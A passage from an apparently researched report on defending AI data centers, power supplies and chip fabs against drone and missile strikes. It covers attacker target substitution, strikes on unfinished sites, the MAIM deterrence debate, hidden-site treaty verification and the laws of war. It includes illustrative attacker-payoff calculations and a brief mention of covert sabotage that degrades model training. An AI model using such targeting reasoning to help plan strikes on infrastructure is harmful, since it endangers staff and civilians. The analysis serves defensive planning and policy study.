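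Bier also finds that separate owners spend more on protection than a central planner would. Each owner benefits from pushing an attack toward a neighbor, who then adds protection too. As the previous section explained, owners can also spend too little, because they don't bear their customers' losses. Both problems can exist at once. Overspending is likely to matter more where several campuses are close together and within reach of the same drones. A government can deal with both problems by planning protection for the whole area, and an insurer that covers many sites has some reason to do the same.

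The defender in Bier's model usually does better by letting the attacker see how it has divided its protection. A hidden wall might still save a building, but an attacker who doesn't know about it won't attack something else or give up because of it.

### Where the attack may move

If a data hall is well protected, a rival's nearest alternative target is its power supply. The cooling plant is similarly exposed, so protection needs to cover the equipment outside the hall as well.

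A fab is a less close substitute for a data center as a target, because existing chips keep working after it closes. It appeals more to a rival in a long AI race than to an enemy that wants banks offline this week. In their model of AI competition, Clancy and Naugle note that a shortage of electricity or water can stop a country from using its chips, and that these supplies take different lengths of time to expand. A rival would generally gain most by reducing whatever is already scarce and slow to replace. A country with many data centers but only one source of new chips should therefore protect that source or find a second one.

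If the owner spreads its computing over many sites, a rival may attack the links between them instead, as the Allies did when they bombed the railways that served Germany's scattered aircraft factories. A distributed AI project therefore needs fiber connections along several routes.

Concrete does not stop cyber sabotage or a disloyal employee. Hendrycks and colleagues describe covert attacks that make a model perform worse than it should, and note that training runs are hard to predict even without interference. A developer might therefore mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. Strict limits on who can change the training code, independent checks on results and clean older copies of the model would help. People need protection too, as the diplomats outside the embassies did. A campus should have shelters and more than one person trained for each essential job.

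An attacker can also keep the same target and change weapons. Ukraine had attacked the Kremniy El chip plant with drones for years before it used cruise missiles in 2026. A defender should therefore estimate the chance of a successful attack separately for each weapon the attacker has. If walls force the attacker to use a $2 million missile instead of a $35,000 drone, they still help, because the attacker has fewer missiles than drones and could have used that one elsewhere.

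### Attacks before a site is finished

Protection takes time to build, and a rival can often watch the work by satellite. The rival may decide to strike before the work is finished.

In the example, an attacker that waits until the campus is protected can expect a value of 54 from attacking the power supply. If it strikes early, with a 0.8 chance of success, it can expect 0.8 times the value of the unfinished campus. Striking early is better if the unfinished campus is worth more than 54 / 0.8, or 67.5. If the defender plans to reduce the expected value of attacking each target to 30, that threshold falls to 37.5. Planning stronger protection therefore gives the attacker more reason to strike early.

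Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before it started up, partly because a later attack could have spread radioactive material. Ukraine has already struck a data center that Sberbank was still building.

The owner can reduce this danger by building the shelters first, arranging temporary air defense during construction and bringing in the chips last. The racks that hold the chips account for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so a finished building without them might be worth only about 33 to the attacker, below both thresholds. The building would be worth more to an attacker who mainly wants to cause delay, because rebuilding might take the owner a year or more, but this order of work still makes sense.

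### When an attacker can't or won't switch

An attacker can only switch to another target if it can reach one. If the power supply and fab in the example are both out of range, cutting the chance that an attack on the campus succeeds from 0.8 to 0.3 brings the full benefit of 50. An armed group with short-range drones may have only one AI site within reach. Iran's drones can reach every part of the UAE but not Arizona.

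An attacker may also hold back because it has too much to lose. Bier models this as an opportunity cost, which includes retaliation, lost aid and the other uses of the same weapons. The attacker strikes only if its best target is worth more than the opportunity cost. If the opportunity cost is 50, the defender in the example can prevent the attack by cutting the chance of success to 0.5 at the campus and 0.83 at the power supply, which takes about 37 units of money. Without the opportunity cost, the defender could spend 50 units and still face an attack worth 45.

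Extra protection is less useful when a rival would already give up a great deal by attacking, because an attack is unlikely anyway. This is why allies spend little on defending themselves from each other. A campus in Wisconsin may be in a similar position while the United States is at peace. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not attack, even though the program was young and China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

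An attacker's motive affects how many alternative targets it has. A state that wants to put economic pressure on a Gulf country can choose among data centers, refineries, ports and desalination plants. If protecting a data center better diverts a drone attack to a desalination plant, the country could easily be worse off. A state that wants to stop a particular AI project has fewer choices. It can attack the project's power supply, chips or staff, but attacking a refinery would do little to slow the training.

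### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should leave large AI projects open to sabotage. Their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on this, because a state would have less reason to hold back from seeking AI dominance if nobody could disable its project.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centers to missile defenses in the Cold War. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. A country with good defenses might have been tempted to strike first, hoping to stop whatever missiles the other side had left to fire back. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to reach formal understandings that they won't fortify their data centers. They fear that even a rumor of fortification could convince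 a rival that someone was about to try for dominance.

They also doubt that burial would work. They estimate that it could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They add that a rival could sabotage the site during construction, or deter the owner by threatening something unrelated to AI. The long delay is plausible for a very large cavern, though nobody has built one. The cost argument is weaker, because burial adds only roughly $1.3 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt, by the estimates in the previous section. Most of the total would therefore pay for chips and equipment that the owner needed anyway.

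The ABM Treaty supports only part of their case. It limited interceptors but left both countries free to put missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Many strategists thought those measures made war less likely, because neither side could hope to destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Protecting an AI campus that is part of a bid for dominance takes away a rival's means of stopping the bid, much as a missile shield would. Protecting one that the armed forces need to defend the country is more like hardening a silo. The same campus might serve both purposes, and a rival could not easily tell which mattered more.

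In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) question whether threats of sabotage can keep the peace for long. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors international limits on AI development. They argue that such threats are stable only while states can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them reliably. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they think this could change. Security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a foreign government to follow the project and interfere with it.

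Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this situation as high. They see one advantage over an unrestricted race, which is that slower development lowers the risk that people lose control of AI. They object mainly that nobody can count on the threats continuing to work.

Dispersion and hardening would make those threats less reliable. Suppose an attack on a single campus has a 70 percent chance of disabling it. If the project is instead spread over ten sites and can continue with three, a rival has to disable at least eight. If the chance at each site is still 70 percent and the results are independent, the rival would succeed only 38 percent of the time. If protection reduced the chance at each site to 40 percent, the rival would succeed about 1 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and a shared weakness such as the software could make the project much easier to stop. Still,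 the companies spreading training across regions to find electricity may be weakening MAIM without intending to.

In 1959 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that vulnerable bombers could tempt an enemy to attack first. By the same reasoning, a government that could lose its only large campus overnight may feel it has to act at the first sign of danger, even if the warning is false. Protecting its sites lets it wait and find out what is happening.

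This argument is weaker for data centers than for nuclear weapons. A country that destroys its enemy's missiles in a first strike makes itself safer, but if it destroys a data center campus, the enemy can still use its missiles to destroy one in return. The pressure to strike first would be strongest if armed forces depended so heavily on AI that losing a campus would stop them from fighting back. In peacetime, the greater danger is probably that one side sees the other's advantage growing and attacks before it is too late.

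Some protection is compatible with both views. Fire walls, nets and transformer shelters can defeat a small drone attack but would not stop a determined major power, so a country could use them against armed groups and still leave its rivals able to enforce MAIM. Deep caverns and dense missile defense are harder to reconcile with both views because they make sense mainly against strong states.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disrupting AI projects with cyberattacks so that they don't need to use bombs. A developer who blocked every cyberattack might therefore push a desperate rival toward missiles. But leaving security weak on purpose would also let criminals and terrorists steal the model, which is a strong reason not to do it.

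Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow is the closest real case, and it gives some support to both sides of the argument over whether burial prompts an early attack. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, warned that as Iran moved work into Fordow it was approaching a "zone of immunity," in which an Israeli attack might fail. Burial therefore created pressure to strike early. But Israel did not openly attack Iran's nuclear sites until 2025, and its American allies had urged it to wait.

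Several kinds of evidence would help settle the dispute for AI:

- How long sabotage delays a leading project, compared with the size of its lead. A threat to cause three months' delay won't deter a state that is two years ahead.
- Whether intelligence agencies can recognize a dangerous project in time, and distinguish it from an ordinary commercial one.
- Whether developers can train leading models across many sites with little loss of efficiency.
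- How rivals respond when a major power begins to fortify a large AI site. If they prepare an attack, the case for keeping sites vulnerable becomes stronger. If they start to negotiate or build shelters of their own, it becomes weaker.

Most of this evidence doesn't exist yet. Until it does, cheap protection against drones is easier to justify than heavy fortification, because it saves equipment in current wars and is much less likely to alarm another major power.

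### Hidden sites and treaty inspections

An underground site can also make an AI treaty harder to enforce. If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful models, inspectors would have to find any undeclared data centers. Burial hides the server halls from satellites and makes them hard to count.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a secret cluster with computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw 150 to 200 MW. They conclude that a state could power and cool the cluster on the seabed but would struggle to repair it. The state would also need specialized shipyards and cable-laying ships. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide, so other countries would have a good chance of noticing the construction.

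Teague and colleagues think a state would find it much easier to hide a cluster underground or inside an ordinary industrial building. Staff could repair the machines, and the digging could pass for mining or other civil work. But they say such sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once running.

The comparison is mainly with underwater data centers, so it doesn't measure how much harder a buried site is to find than a surface campus. The difference is probably large during construction and smaller afterward, because a buried site must still release its heat. A 200 MW site would need to circulate about 4.8 cubic meters of water a second if the water warmed by 10°C. Inspectors could look for large cooling plants and warm water outlets, and compare the area's electricity use with what nearby industry should need.

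Protection doesn't require secrecy, however. A country could declare a buried data center and let inspectors count the racks brought in. If the site had only a few entrances, this might be simpler than watching a large surface campus. But the inspectors would need to know about every tunnel, and empty halls excavated for future expansion would make them suspicious.

The owner would have its own reason to resist inspection, because detailed knowledge of the layout could help an enemy plan an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do part of the inspection. It would examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the project was following the rules, so that human inspectors learned no secrets. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspection system. It could check what the declared computers were doing, but it couldn't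 rule out undeclared computers hidden elsewhere.

A treaty might therefore permit burial on condition that the owner declares the site before digging and accepts regular inspections. That would also help with MAIM, since a rival that can check a site has less reason to assume the worst about it.

### Military use and the law of war

The laws of war protect civilian buildings from deliberate attack. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, a building is a military target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a similar definition, which it interprets more broadly to include objects that help sustain an enemy's war effort.

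An ordinary commercial data center is therefore a civilian object. It can lose its legal protection from attack if an army uses it to run operations or choose targets. The rule also covers intended future use, so a building under construction for the armed forces might already be a military objective. Russia said that the Ukrainian military had been using the data center it struck at Vyshhorod in December 2026. Such use would matter legally, but Russia's claim alone doesn't prove it.

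Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A data hall that runs an army's software may also store a hospital's records. Lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of data or online services when nobody is physically hurt, so it isn't clear how much legal protection a hall gets from its civilian customers.

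Concrete walls, nets and backup generators don't turn a civilian data center into a military target. But if there is a missile launcher on the site, enemy forces may lawfully attack the launcher and its crew. The building beside it doesn't automatically become a target too, but it is more likely to be damaged. Private guards who fire at enemy aircraft may lose their protection from attack while they are taking part in the fighting. Where possible, an owner should rely on launchers that are some distance away and have military crews.

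The simplest way to protect a site's legal status is to keep military computing in separate buildings, preferably at separate locations. Cloud software often mixes military and commercial work by moving jobs to whichever servers are free. If military jobs move among ten commercial sites, an enemy may claim that all ten are legitimate targets. A provider with military customers could restrict their work to named sites and keep records that show this.

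Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers far from cities to keep people out of danger in an attack. The protocol also requires defenders to keep military targets away from crowded areas where they can. But an attack on a remote military data center would be easier to justify because it would endanger fewer civilians.

These rules apply once a war has begun. Whether a state may legally start one depends on the United Nations Charter, which allows force in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a rival's campus in peacetime to stop a breakthrough would have great difficulty justifying the strike legally, however dangerous it believed the model to be.
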